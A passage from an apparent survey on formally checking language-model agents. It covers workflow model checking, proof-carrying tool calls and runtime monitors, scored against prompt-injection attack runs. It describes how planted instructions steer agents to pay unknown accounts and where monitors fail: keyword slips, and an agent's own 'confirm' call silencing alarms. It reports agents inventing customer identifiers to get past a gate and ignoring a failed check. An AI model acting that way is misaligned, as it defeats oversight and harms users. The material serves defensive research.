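| Round | New pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | (read, waiting) |
| 2 | (ask, waiting) |
| 3 | (approved, safe), (close, waiting), (retry, waiting) |
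| 4 | (pay, safe), (pay, broken) |

The pair (pay, broken) shows that the workflow can break the rule. Tracing it back gives the run read, ask, retry, pay, in which the agent paid without a reply from the manager.

The developer repairs the workflow by making *retry* lead to *ask* instead of *pay*. A new search reaches nine pairs. Four combine "waiting" with *read*, *ask*, *retry* or *close*, and five combine "safe" with *ask*, *approved*, *pay*, *retry* or *close*. None contains "broken", so no run breaks the rule, however many times it repeats the loop.

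This result covers only the formula that the search used. The faulty workflow also allowed the run *read, ask, approved, pay, retry, pay*, which satisfies ¬pay W approved but uses one approval for two payments. The repair also fixes this, because every payment now comes directly after an approval. However, if the manager never replies, the repaired workflow alternates between *ask* and *retry* forever, which breaks the rule "every invoice is eventually closed". A model checker finds such a breach by searching for a loop that never passes through *close*. This is enough because there are finitely many pairs, so an endless run has to repeat one.

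Many agents have no fixed workflow, and the model can call any tool at any time. The search then immediately finds a run that goes from read to pay without an approval. If the company adds a gate that allows a payment only when the invoice is on the gate's list of usable approvals, the search can include that list. The proof is then about the gate, so it holds for any language model behind it.

### How fast the number of states grows

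The search must track everything that affects what may happen next. With 20 invoices, a gate's list of usable approvals can have 2²⁰ possible contents, about a million. If ten invoices are in progress at once and each can be in any of the nine pairs, there are 9¹⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion. Kadaboina's search of a model with only three claims ran out of capacity for the same reason.

If a rule applies to each invoice separately, the company can check one invoice and apply the result to all of them, as long as the invoices don't affect each other. This doesn't work for a limit on total spending, which depends on all the invoices together.

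According to Dantas and colleagues' survey, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of an agent's plan, and existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. The invoice workflow avoids this growth because its loop returns to pairs the search has already visited. A longer formula can also make the automaton exponentially larger. No general algorithm exists for some questions about what a group of agents can achieve together if the agents can't fully observe each other's state.

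### Agentproof: checking workflows from their code

Developers who use agent frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI already define workflows as graphs in code. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts these graphs automatically from four such frameworks. The tool compiles temporal rules into automata, searches the pairs as above and reports the path to any breach it finds.

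The tool also has a simpler test for human review. It deletes every step in which a person takes part and then checks whether the agent can still reach a sensitive action. In the faulty invoice workflow, deleting *approved* leaves the path read, ask, retry, pay, so the workflow correctly fails the test. But if the developer marks *ask* as the human step, deleting it cuts off every path to *pay*, and the workflow passes because the agent always consults a person before paying, even though it can pay without that person's approval.

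For LangGraph, the tool currently identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names. A review step called "manager_check" would therefore cause a false alarm. A step called "humanize_text" would presumably count as a review, which is the more dangerous mistake.

One of the 15 example rules, "deploy approval", is written as `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, so the approval can come after the deployment. A run with one deployment and no approval also passes, because the automaton reports a breach only if a second deployment comes before an approval. The rule language has no past operators and allows no negation inside "until", so a user who wants prior approval has to rely on the test that deletes human steps.

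Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate mistakes. It found that 5 had structural defects, such as dead ends, and 10 had no human step. These figures don't show how common such defects are in practice. Their comparison with ordinary testing is more informative. They generated ten random runs of each workflow, and the graph search found a missing review that none of those runs exposed.

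Structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps. The team didn't time temporal rules at that size. The largest search with a temporal rule covered 24 pairs.

The search follows every connection in the graph, including those the program's conditions rule out. Suppose *retry* in the faulty workflow led to *pay* only after an earlier payment attempt. Then the run with the unanswered request could never happen, but the tool would still report it. The search misses no breach if the graph and the automaton are correct, but it can raise false alarms. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how many it raises.

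### AgentVerify: accuracy on finished runs

*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint without peer review, also treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite-state machine. Its main result, 86.67 percent accuracy on 15 synthetic scenarios, comes from analysing finished runs rather than from proof before deployment. A model built from one recorded run contains only that run, so the analysis can't establish whether other runs would comply.

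Simple checks before and after each action reached 80 percent, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The preprint's own run-time monitor reached only 6.67 percent and caught none of the most serious failures. It waits a fixed number of steps for a required event, but the violations in the harder scenarios spanned more steps. The monitor for the invoice agent's approval rule doesn't have this problem because it keeps each approval on its list until a payment or revocation removes it.

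The preprint has 23 ready-made formulas. One requires approval before a high-risk tool call, but another accepts human confirmation up to k steps after a critical action. A company that picked the second formula for payments would allow the agent to pay before a human had confirmed the payment.

### A proof for every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) lets the agent choose its own steps but requires a proof for each tool call. The parties agree on conditions that must hold at every moment and on a model of each tool, which describes every state that could arise during a call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and only then carries out the call.

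For a call with input i in state s, the agent has to prove

(there is s′: D(i, s, s′)) ∧ for all s′: (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

Here D(i, s, s′) means the tool's model allows state s′ during the call, and C(s′) means the agreed conditions hold in s′. The agent may not see the whole state, so the proof has to cover every s that fits what the agent sees and satisfies the conditions. Without the first half of the formula, the agent could make any call that the model doesn't cover, because the second half would be vacuously true.

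Suppose the company limits payments to 50,000 euros a month, including bank fees, which are at most 50 euros per payment. The agent has already spent 46,000 this month. A payment of 3,900 would bring the total to at most 49,950, so the agent can prove that the limit holds. A payment of 3,960 could bring the total to 50,010, so no valid proof exists. The company does not have to set a separate limit for single payments.

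The company can enforce the approval rule by making a usable approval a precondition of the payment tool. But proofs take time to write and check, so a proof has to allow for changes in the meantime. If the model lets the manager revoke an approval at any moment, the agent can't prove that the approval will still be valid when the payment starts. The company would have to make approvals irrevocable for a short period or have the payment tool check the approval just before paying.

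Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agreed conditions hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. In their example, a travel agent receives an email with instructions to send a client's passport to an unknown address. The Airlock blocks the call without having to recognise the trick, because the agent can't prove that the recipient is allowed.

The parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, to answer questions that no formula can, and treat its verdict as true. The invoice company could use one to decide whether a source supports a claim. The proof would then show only that the expert accepted the claim, not that the source supports it.

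### Action certificates

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives each action a precondition and a postcondition, a method named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. For pay(17), the precondition could be that a usable approval exists, and the postcondition that the payment is recorded and the approval has been used. The recorded payment could then be the precondition for writing the ledger entry. The proof checker Lean, which Ciliberto and colleagues also use, checks every step, and the steps combine into a certificate for the whole run.

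In a sandbox test with file operations, this check blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, compared with 28 percent for a list of forbidden patterns. Koomullil's target was 95 percent. The check blocked none of the legitimate but destructive actions. It missed the target because its conditions left out some of the circumstances that made an action unsafe. The log of missed attacks showed which clauses to add, but a company would get such a log only after someone had attacked its agent or tested it thoroughly.

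### What the proofs assume about tools

Each method relies on a description of what the tools do:

- Xavier and colleagues represent a tool by its name. Their result holds for the real system only if the tool has no other effect that matters to the rule. A "read invoice" tool that also triggered scheduled payments would make it wrong.
- *AgentVerify* needs a function, written by hand, that turns each logged event into a state. If the tool did something that the log or this function leaves out, the analysis misses it.
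- Ciliberto and colleagues require the tool's model to include every state that can arise during a call, including those caused by failures or by other people.
- Hoare-style proofs such as Koomullil's assume that if the precondition holds, the real tool brings about the stated postcondition.

The repaired invoice workflow relies on such an assumption, that an error from the bank means the money hasn't left. If the bank makes the payment and only the confirmation gets lost, the agent asks the manager again and pays a second time. Both payments have a valid approval, so the approval rule still holds.

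In a proof-carrying contract, the payment tool's model would have to include the state "money sent, no confirmation". If the contract also limited the agent to one payment per invoice, the agent couldn't prove that a second attempt was allowed until it knew whether the first had gone through.

### A review of 38 studies

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. They found problems at each stage.

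**Specification.** A proof based on a wrong formula gives false assurance, however good the model checker is. Language models often write formal descriptions that are valid but don't have the intended meaning. On one benchmark of planning problems, 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's descriptions were valid, but only 24.8 percent had the intended meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o is an old model, and planning problems differ from temporal rules. For temporal formulas, one translation tool was correct in 44 to 86 percent of cases, depending on how it resolved ambiguities.

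Checks before execution were the most common kind in the review, but most of them need a finite workflow defined in advance. The review concludes that they can't be used for agents that make up their plans as they go, which is true of checks on workflow graphs. Ciliberto and colleagues, whose work appeared after the review's search, avoid this limit by proving that the checking program is safe whatever the agent plans.

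**Enforcement.** Monitoring was the most mature approach, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. In one study of customer-service tasks, a gate blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they invented customer identifiers to get past the gate. The low figure may not apply to other agents or gates, because the study used two fairly small open-weight models, and task completion rose slightly in Agent-C's tests of stronger models on the same benchmark.

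No method in the review met all five criteria: catching every violation, raising no false alarms, being practical for long plans, preserving the intended meaning and not making the agent less useful. Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scheme from medicine, to rate the certainty of nine main claims, and seven received the lowest rating. Most of those seven rest on a single study in a narrow setting.

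One person selected the review's studies. Three of its authors later checked the selection and found 11 relevant papers that had been missed and three included papers that they judged out of scope. The review's field-wide percentages are therefore rough, but the missing papers are unlikely to turn so many single-study results into well-replicated ones.

### Does the proof apply to the deployed agent?

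Every proof in this section is about a description of the system. Ciliberto and colleagues repeat Smith's (1985) point that a proof can relate a system to a model, but not the model to the world. The repaired workflow never pays without approval, but the company still might if someone adds a shortcut for urgent invoices next month or the agent finds the bank password in a file.

Ciliberto and colleagues add three assumptions to extend the proof from the contract to the world. The recorded state must remain a correct description of the world, the conditions on that record must be enough to give the parties the protection they want, and the agent must have no way to act except through the Airlock. None of these assumptions depends on how the agent reasons, so the objection is less damaging than it would be to a proof about the language model itself. The behavior of software, banks and access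 rights remains uncertain, but the company can investigate it before choosing an agent.

It can also monitor some of the assumptions while the agent runs. Each row of the workflow table can become a formula, with X as the weak next and only the events for invoice x in the trace:

G (ask(x) → X (approved(x) ∨ close(x) ∨ retry(x)))

The search covered every run that starts with *read* and satisfies all six formulas. Every rule proved for the workflow therefore holds for those runs, provided the predicates are correct. A gate can also refuse any proposed step that isn't in the table.

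Xavier and colleagues similarly offer automata that can run as monitors, and warn that a graph that changes during a run needs to be checked again. They also propose checking each new version of a workflow automatically before it goes live, which should catch the shortcut for urgent invoices.

Assumptions about tools are harder to monitor in time. If the bank charges a fee of 80 euros when the model allows at most 50, the monitor can report that the model is wrong only after the company has paid. The agent can test other assumptions before relying on them. For example, *retry* could look up the payment's reference number at the bank before the agent asks for another approval, which would prevent most double payments after a lost confirmation.

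A payment made with the stolen password wouldn't appear in the trace. The company has to prevent it by keeping the password away from the agent. If that fails, the company can discover the payment only from the bank statement.

The proof is useful even if the company needs a gate anyway. A gate in the faulty workflow would act only when the agent tried to pay without a usable approval, either because the manager hadn't replied or because a payment that ended in a bank error had already used the approval. The gate would refuse the payment, and because *retry* leads nowhere else, the invoice would be stuck there. A search with the single-use rule can find both problems before the agent handles any invoices.

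## How well do the checks work on recorded agent runs?

A search of a workflow shows which runs are possible, but not how well a rule separates good runs from bad ones in practice. To measure that, researchers take recorded runs that someone has already labelled and evaluate the formulas on each one. They then count the bad runs that the formulas flag and the good runs that they flag by mistake. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an October 2026 study by Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, does this for thousands of runs with MonPoly, the monitor for MFOTL formulas. (Kekatos also led the simulation with the military planner.)

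### Five rules and three collections of runs

The team wrote five rules with the same form:

for all a: G (risky(a) → once approved(a))

Each rule replaces risky(a) with one class of action:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destructive | Delete, cancel, purge |
| Removing a protection | Disable, unlock |
| Financial | Pay, transfer, buy |
| Sending data out | Send an email, share, upload |
| Changing a device or setting | Set, adjust, execute |

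A program assigns the class by looking for such words in the tool's name. It recognises approvals the same way, by words such as "confirm" or "approve". The rules lack approval binding, so one approval covers every later action in the run.

The runs come from three public collections. In AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The team used 6,803 of its runs with the model GPT-4o, 6,680 with an attack and 123 without. STAC has 483 attacks, each made of tool calls that look harmless individually but do damage in the last step. R-Judge has 571 agent records that its makers labelled safe or unsafe.

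| Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains, at the harmful step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Two other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly, so the mistakes come from the rules and the records, not from the monitoring program. R-Judge has the lowest detection rate because most of its unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, which can't be detected from the order of tool calls.

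The false alarms make these rules unsuitable as a gate. Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues recommend them only for selecting runs that a person should review, but where attacks are rare, most of the selected runs would be harmless. If 10 of 1,000 runs contained a successful attack, the rules would flag about 7 of those 10 and about 290 harmless runs. The results also vary by type of work. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless runs, compared with 16.5 and 11.1 percent in its travel tasks.

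In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call. A gate could have stopped those runs in time, but an ordinary payment or email the user had asked for may have set off the early alarm.

The main AgentDojo figures come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across 22 models in the collection, detection rates ranged from 48.4 to 91.7 percent and false alarm rates from 16.7 to 34.8 percent, so the GPT-4o figures don't apply to today's agents. A replay also can't show what an agent would do after a gate refused its call, so the study measures alarms, not prevented attacks or lost work.

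### Why the rules only detected risky actions

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so *once approved(a)* is false at every position. The formula risky(a) → once approved(a) is then true only when risky(a) is false, and the whole rule reduces to

for all a: G ¬risky(a)

This is an absence rule, and a list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. Banking tasks trigger so many false alarms because the user asked the agent to make payments.

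AgentDojo runs contain no user approvals, so better software for reading the logs wouldn't find any. Each run has exactly one user message, which states the task at the start, whereas an approval has to come after the agent has proposed something. None of AgentDojo's 68 tools is for requesting approval either.

STAC chains average 2.61 user messages, so users could give approval. The team searched these messages for explicit permission and found it in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3 (0.6 percent of all chains). The attacks work because the agent takes that step without returning to the user.

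One of the missed STAC attacks shows what can go wrong even when the log has an approval. In chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and deletes the entry. The rule treats the third call as an approval and raises no alarm, although the agent made that call itself. (The paper puts all 136 missed chains down to final actions outside the five classes, but this one ends in a deletion.)

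The team also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark used to test Agent-C, to see whether approvals are missing from agent logs in general. The benchmark's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing an order or booking.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the change | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

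In all 1,039 τ-bench runs with an approval, the customer was answering a message in which the agent had made no tool call, as expected after a proposal. But 88.7 percent of τ-bench runs contain a change, so about four in ten runs with a change have no recognised approval before it. The agent may not have asked for approval, or the search may have missed the customer's answer. The study doesn't determine which, and it doesn't check whether each approval matched the change that followed. τ-bench also has no labelled attacks, so the team couldn't measure attack detection on it. The team suggests a new benchmark that combines AgentDojo's attacks with conversations like those in τ-bench.

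Better records seem to help the checks find violations. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent's provider deposit money and pay the user if a recorded run breaks a promised rule. Across three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, their checks flagged 63.6 percent of the runs that contained a violation. When they changed the agent software to log permissions and security-relevant data in a structured form, the share rose to 79.8 percent, while false alarms rose only from 6.7 to 7.4 percent. Each approval record is tied to an exact tool and inputs, a link that the five general rules lack. The figures don't separate the effect of the approval records from that of the other added data.

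Many products would produce logs that, like AgentDojo's, record no approvals. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and Wang, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source agent applications and development kits and found that 32 have no approval step by default. A company using one of those 32 would have to add that step before an approval rule could distinguish approved payments from unapproved ones.

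### Checking the payee

A log that records no approvals may still contain facts that separate good runs from bad. Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays an account that appears in the past transactions. In the other run, an email asks for a payment to an account that appears only in that email.

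The last call has the same form in both runs, so a rule about payments in general can't distinguish them. A rule that refers to the payee can:

for all p: G (transfer(p) → once known(p))

Here known(p) means account p appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. A similar rule, tested on emails in AgentDojo's office tasks, counts a recipient as known if the address appeared in a field such as a contact or meeting participant.

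| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: payment to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office: any data sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

(The 79.2 percent in this table is the detection rate of the payment rule alone. By coincidence, it equals the share of harmless banking runs that all five rules together flagged.)

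The banking rule removed nearly half of the false alarms but missed about one in nine of the attacks that the general rule had caught. It would miss an attack that sends money to an account already in the history. The drop in false alarms for GPT-4o was only five runs, or 20 percentage points, which is near the top of the range for the 22 models. The median drop was 8 points. The team reports very small p-values for the improvement, but the new rule can only remove alarms, so false alarms could not have increased.

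The gain is also smaller when the other general rules are kept, because they still flag many of the same harmless runs. With both new rules in the set, false alarms across all four types of AgentDojo task fell from 29.0 to 24.2 percent, and detection fell from 69.9 to 69.4 percent.

The invoice agent's payee rule can only supplement the manager's approval, because a known supplier can send a fraudulent invoice and an honest new supplier is unknown until its first payment.

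A program is a good choice for checking such rules because comparing addresses requires no judgement. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) asked language models to check a similar rule, that the agent must not email anyone whose address the user hadn't mentioned. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random violating run as more suspicious than a random compliant one. A small model that read whole runs scored 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.84 when it read its own short account of each run, written beforehand without knowing the rule. The researchers' script determined the correct answers by comparing the addresses. Larger models may do better, but they would be slower and less predictable than the script.

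### Trusting only answers to the agent's own lookups

Content that an attacker plants in the agent's reading material can defeat a naive provenance check by making an unknown payee look known. To prevent this, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues count a payee as known only if the account appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent actually issued. With t as the identifier of a lookup, their definition is equivalent to

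known(p) = there is t: result(t, p) ∧ prev lookup(t)

Account p becomes known if the agent asks the bank for past transactions and the bank's response contains p. An account that appears only in text formatted like a bank record does not become known, because no lookup returned that text.

The repaired check resisted all the planted content in the team's test. On runs without planted content, it flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as the naive check did (403 of 576 attacks and 6 of 25 harmless runs in banking). A company that tested only on such runs would have no reason to prefer the repaired check.

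The result covers only the kinds of planted content the team tried. An attacker who can forge a lookup, or who controls the system that answers it, can still get an account treated as known. For example, if a fraudster persuades a clerk to replace a supplier's account number in the company's database with the fraudster's own, the agent's lookup will return that account and the check will accept it.

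The definition also assumes that each answer comes directly after its lookup. If an agent sends two lookups together, the first answer may arrive after the second request, and the formula would then reject it even though it is genuine. Replacing *prev* with *once* fixes this, but the monitor must then accept only one answer per lookup, or a later forged answer with the same identifier would also count as genuine.

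The team proposes three further conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must specify the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must be explicitly confirmed. The collections lack the data to test any of them.

### Errors in classifying tools

The team labelled 54 tools by hand to measure how often the program put a tool in the wrong class. The program's labels matched the team's for 47 tools, or 87 percent.

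Some errors had large effects. The program first treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Because "Slack" contains those letters, every call to a tool that adds or removes Slack users counted as an approval and switched off all later alarms in the run. The program also mistook tools that only list transactions for payment tools. Correcting these and similar mistakes raised detection from 61.6 to 70.1 percent and lowered false alarms from 31.7 to 29.3 percent. The paper reports these changes, but it also states that the team never adjusted the keywords.

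The published list still has other problems. For example, it treats "grant" as a sign of approval, so a tool called `grant_access` would count as an approval, even though giving someone access is itself risky.

More accurate classification can increase false alarms. When the team replaced the program's classes with the hand labels for those 54 tools, detection on AgentDojo rose to 79.9 percent and false alarms rose to 43.9 percent. The false-alarm rate in the main results was lower, at 29.3 percent, partly because the program missed some risky tools that harmless runs also used.

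People find it hard to classify actions too. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a reviewer rated how reversible each tool's effects are, mostly by approving ratings an AI system had proposed. The ratings matched a draft register for only 75 of 148 tools. Some disagreements were about who can undo the action.

### Time limits and missing fields

None of the three collections has real time stamps, so Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits.

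| Rule | Complies | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out requires consent from the last 24 hours | Consent 12 hours earlier | Consent 48 hours earlier |
| A device gets at most two commands in any 6 hours | Two commands in 6 hours | A third command in 6 hours |
| An action requires authorisation from the last 8 hours | Authorisation 6 hours earlier | Authorisation 40 hours earlier |

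MonPoly gave the expected verdict each time, and also on 1,400 artificial traces. These results confirm that it computes the time limits correctly, but they don't show that such rules would catch attacks on real agents. The printed formula for the last rule also counts a request as an authorisation, so the invoice agent would satisfy it just by asking the manager.

The team proposes that future collections record twelve fields for each event. For the payment of invoice 17, they might look like this:

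| Fields | Possible content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 09:31 | Time limits |
| actor, session_id | The invoice agent, today's session | Who acted, and in which session |
| tool, action | Payment tool, pay | Class of action |
| object, recipient | Invoice 17, the supplier's account | Tying an approval or payee check to this payment |
| source, trust_domain | Past transactions, the bank's system | Whether to trust the payee's account |
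| approval_id | The manager's decision at 09:30 | The approval rule |
| state_before, state_after | Unpaid, paid | Rules about changes of state |

The agent's software has all this information when it calls a tool, so recording it should take little extra work. But if the agent never gives the user a chance to approve, approval_id stays empty and the fields don't help.

The list also lacks a field for the amount or the full arguments, although the team's condition on approvals requires the exact amount. It has no field for reversibility either, although the team notes that the three collections lack this information. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a different format that stores the proposed arguments, the approver's identity and the prompt the approver saw, so a monitor could compare what the manager saw with what the agent paid.

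The log also needs protection from later changes, but Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared.

### Violations in successful runs

Recorded runs can also show how often an agent reaches the right result in a forbidden way. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 customer-service runs for a phone company from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In one, the agent reads that a phone line's contract has ended but restores the line anyway, and the benchmark scores the run as a success. The rule it broke has the same form as the rule against altering records:

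for all x: G (ended(x) → G ¬restore(x))

The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 of the runs. Checking the agent's actions against such rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, so 160 of the 225 runs that the benchmark passed appear to break a rule. Similarly, a company that tested its invoice agent only by whether the right suppliers got paid could overlook missing approvals.

Event rules still miss some failures. In another run, the agent reads twice that a customer has data left, tells the customer so, and then sells a top-up that would be justified only if the data had run out. To detect this, Huang adds a record of which facts support each action and whether they still hold. Huang also cautions that unflagged runs aren't evidence of compliance, since a checker can find only the failures it covers.

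### VIGIL: rules from an agent's instructions

The five general rules apply the same requirement to every agent. *VIGIL*, a system from June 2026, takes its rules from the documentation of agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of work. It works in three steps:

1. It turns each call in the run into an event with an action, named arguments, an output and a status.
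2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the documentation into rules, using only actions and values that occur in the run. The rules mostly follow fixed patterns such as absence, precedence and response.
3. The solver Z3 checks each rule against the events. If a rule fails, the solver identifies the call responsible.

In the paper's main example, an agent processes video from a car's camera. It estimates how the camera moved and uses the estimate to find moving objects. The documentation requires the agent to validate certain intermediate results before using them:

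for all x: G (use(x) ∧ needscheck(x) → once validated(x))

The agent validates the format of its final output but never the motion estimate. Every call looks normal, and the variable x is the only sign that the agent validated the wrong item.

The team tested VIGIL on 152 runs they had labelled by hand, 72 with a violation and 80 without. They compared it with AgentSpec; Progent, which uses lists of permitted calls; and Claude Opus 4.6, which judged whole runs.

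| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL caught 95.8 percent of violations and flagged exactly 10 percent of harmless runs, although the abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10 percent. The choice of runs favours VIGIL because the team left out ambiguous cases and kept a violation only if the trace clearly showed both the broken rule and the events responsible. Real logs contain ambiguous cases, so VIGIL would probably do worse on them.

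Much of the result depends on linking one step to another. With the arguments removed from the events, rules could refer only to actions, and the share of violations caught fell to 63.9 percent. The systems differed little on AgentDojo, where one call usually reveals the violation. VIGIL caught 99.3 percent of violations there, and AgentSpec caught 96.7 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 70.1 percent for the five general rules, because the VIGIL evaluation used a different selection of runs and its own scoring.

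*VIGIL* describes two causes of error. One violation was missed because the trace contained only the call to a script, which created an archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. One false alarm occurred because the language model omitted "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so the rule also applied to a single change.

Taking the vocabulary from the run creates another risk. If the invoice agent never asks for approval, the run may contain no action that the language model can use to write the approval rule. When VIGIL can't express a clause, it reports the clause as "unsupported". A company should treat that report as a reason to hold the payment, since the missing approval request may itself be the violation.

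The team also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with skills that companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks had published. It raised 44 alarms, 34 of which the team confirmed as violations. Nobody checked the other runs for missed violations, so this test doesn't show what share VIGIL caught. In one confirmed case, a skill's instructions required the agent to stop if a Databricks program was outdated. The version check failed, and the agent continued anyway. Other cases came from gaps in the instructions. For example, one NVIDIA skill didn't limit how often an agent could resubmit a failed job, a problem NVIDIA acknowledged. All these runs used stand-ins for the external programs, so VIGIL identified calls it would have blocked but didn't prevent any real damage.

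No independent test of VIGIL appears to have been published since. *AgentSpy* (2026) draws on the two benchmarks that supplied VIGIL's 152 runs, but tests its own general rules. Those rules flagged four of five kinds of attack through malicious skills and raised no alarms on harmless tasks.

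## Where do the formulas come from, and how do they go wrong?

One of VIGIL's false alarms arose because a language model dropped the word "bulk" while turning a sentence into a rule. People make such mistakes too, often because the original sentence is ambiguous.

### One sentence, three formulas

Suppose the company also lets its agent refund customers who have paid twice, and the handbook says "refunds need manager approval". Let refund(x) mean that the agent refunds order x, and approved(x) that a manager approves it. Three people could write three different rules:

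- A: for all x: G (refund(x) → once approved(x)). The approval comes first, and one approval covers repeated refunds of the same order.
- B: for all x: G (refund(x) → prev(¬refund(x) since approved(x))). Each refund needs an approval of its own.
- C: for all x: G (refund(x) → F approved(x)). The agent may refund first, and a manager signs off later.

Short traces separate them:

| Trace | A | B | C |
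|---|---|---|---|
| 1. approved(5), refund(5), refund(5) | True | False | False |
| 2. refund(5), approved(5) | False | False | True |
| 3. approved(5), refund(5) | True | True | False |

Trace 1 distinguishes A from B, and trace 2 distinguishes C from both. A manager who can't read the formulas can still choose one by answering two questions. May the agent refund order 5 twice after one approval? May it refund the order an hour before the approval? B is the right formula if both answers are no, and A is right if only the first answer is yes.

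If the answer to the second question is yes, none of the three formulas fits. A manager who allows late approvals surely allows early ones too, but C is false on trace 3, the ordinary case, because F ignores the past. The condition has to be "once approved(x) ∨ F approved(x)".

A program can find such traces. For a single order, it turns two formulas into automata, runs them side by side and searches for the shortest trace on which their verdicts differ. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent. The method can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share, such as when every author forgot that managers can revoke approvals.

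### Translating with several models

Early translation programs sorted English sentences into Dwyer and colleagues' patterns. Later ones trained small language models on pairs of sentences and formulas, and most recent ones prompt a large model. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, add the search for separating traces:

1. Several language models each write a formula for the same text.
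2. A program turns the formulas into automata and finds traces that one formula accepts and the others reject, or the reverse.
3. A judging step compares these traces with the English text and decides which ones should comply.
4. The models revise their formulas, and the cycle repeats until the formulas converge or a limit on the number of rounds ends it.

On benchmarks without ambiguous sentences, this method scored 8 to 18 percentage points higher than the previous best system. The team also tried it on Virginia's driving law, for which no reference formulas exist. Of 106 formulas reviewed, 89 met a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so some of the 89 may still be wrong.

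Their audit of older benchmarks casts doubt on earlier systems' high scores. In one dataset, 76 percent of the test examples also appeared in the training data. Other sentences were ambiguous. For example, "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there" could either allow or forbid an earlier visit to AP2. The reference formulas were consistently based on the lenient reading, so a system trained on them could score higher by learning that convention, without understanding English any better.

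The older sentences are also much easier than real rules. Four models wrote formulas with the same meaning for 86.7 percent of entries in a benchmark averaging 9 words per entry, but for 25 percent in the driving law, where entries average 273 words. A company handbook probably lies somewhere in between.

*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses a different check, back-translation. It prompts a model to turn the formula back into precise English, then prompts a judge to score the match with the original from 0 to 100 on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. This should catch a lost time limit. But if formula B came back as "refunds need manager approval", it would get full marks, even though that sentence also fits formula A.

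### Tying words to tools

A formula with the right structure can still refer to the wrong events. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, separate three steps, shown here for the refund rule:

1. Lifting replaces phrases with placeholders: "prop1 needs prop2".
2. Translation turns the result into a formula: ¬prop1 W prop2.
3. Grounding ties each placeholder to a predicate that a program can evaluate.

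The third step requires knowledge of the company's systems. The agent might return money through a refund tool, a credit note or an ordinary bank transfer. If refund(x) covers only the refund tool, the other two routes need no approval.

Their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, has thousands of sentences from three invented settings. Each sentence comes with its formula, a dictionary of predicates, one trace that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it. The table shows the best result for each step.

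| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the phrases (average overlap with the correct ones) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translating with placeholders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding every phrase in a sentence | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
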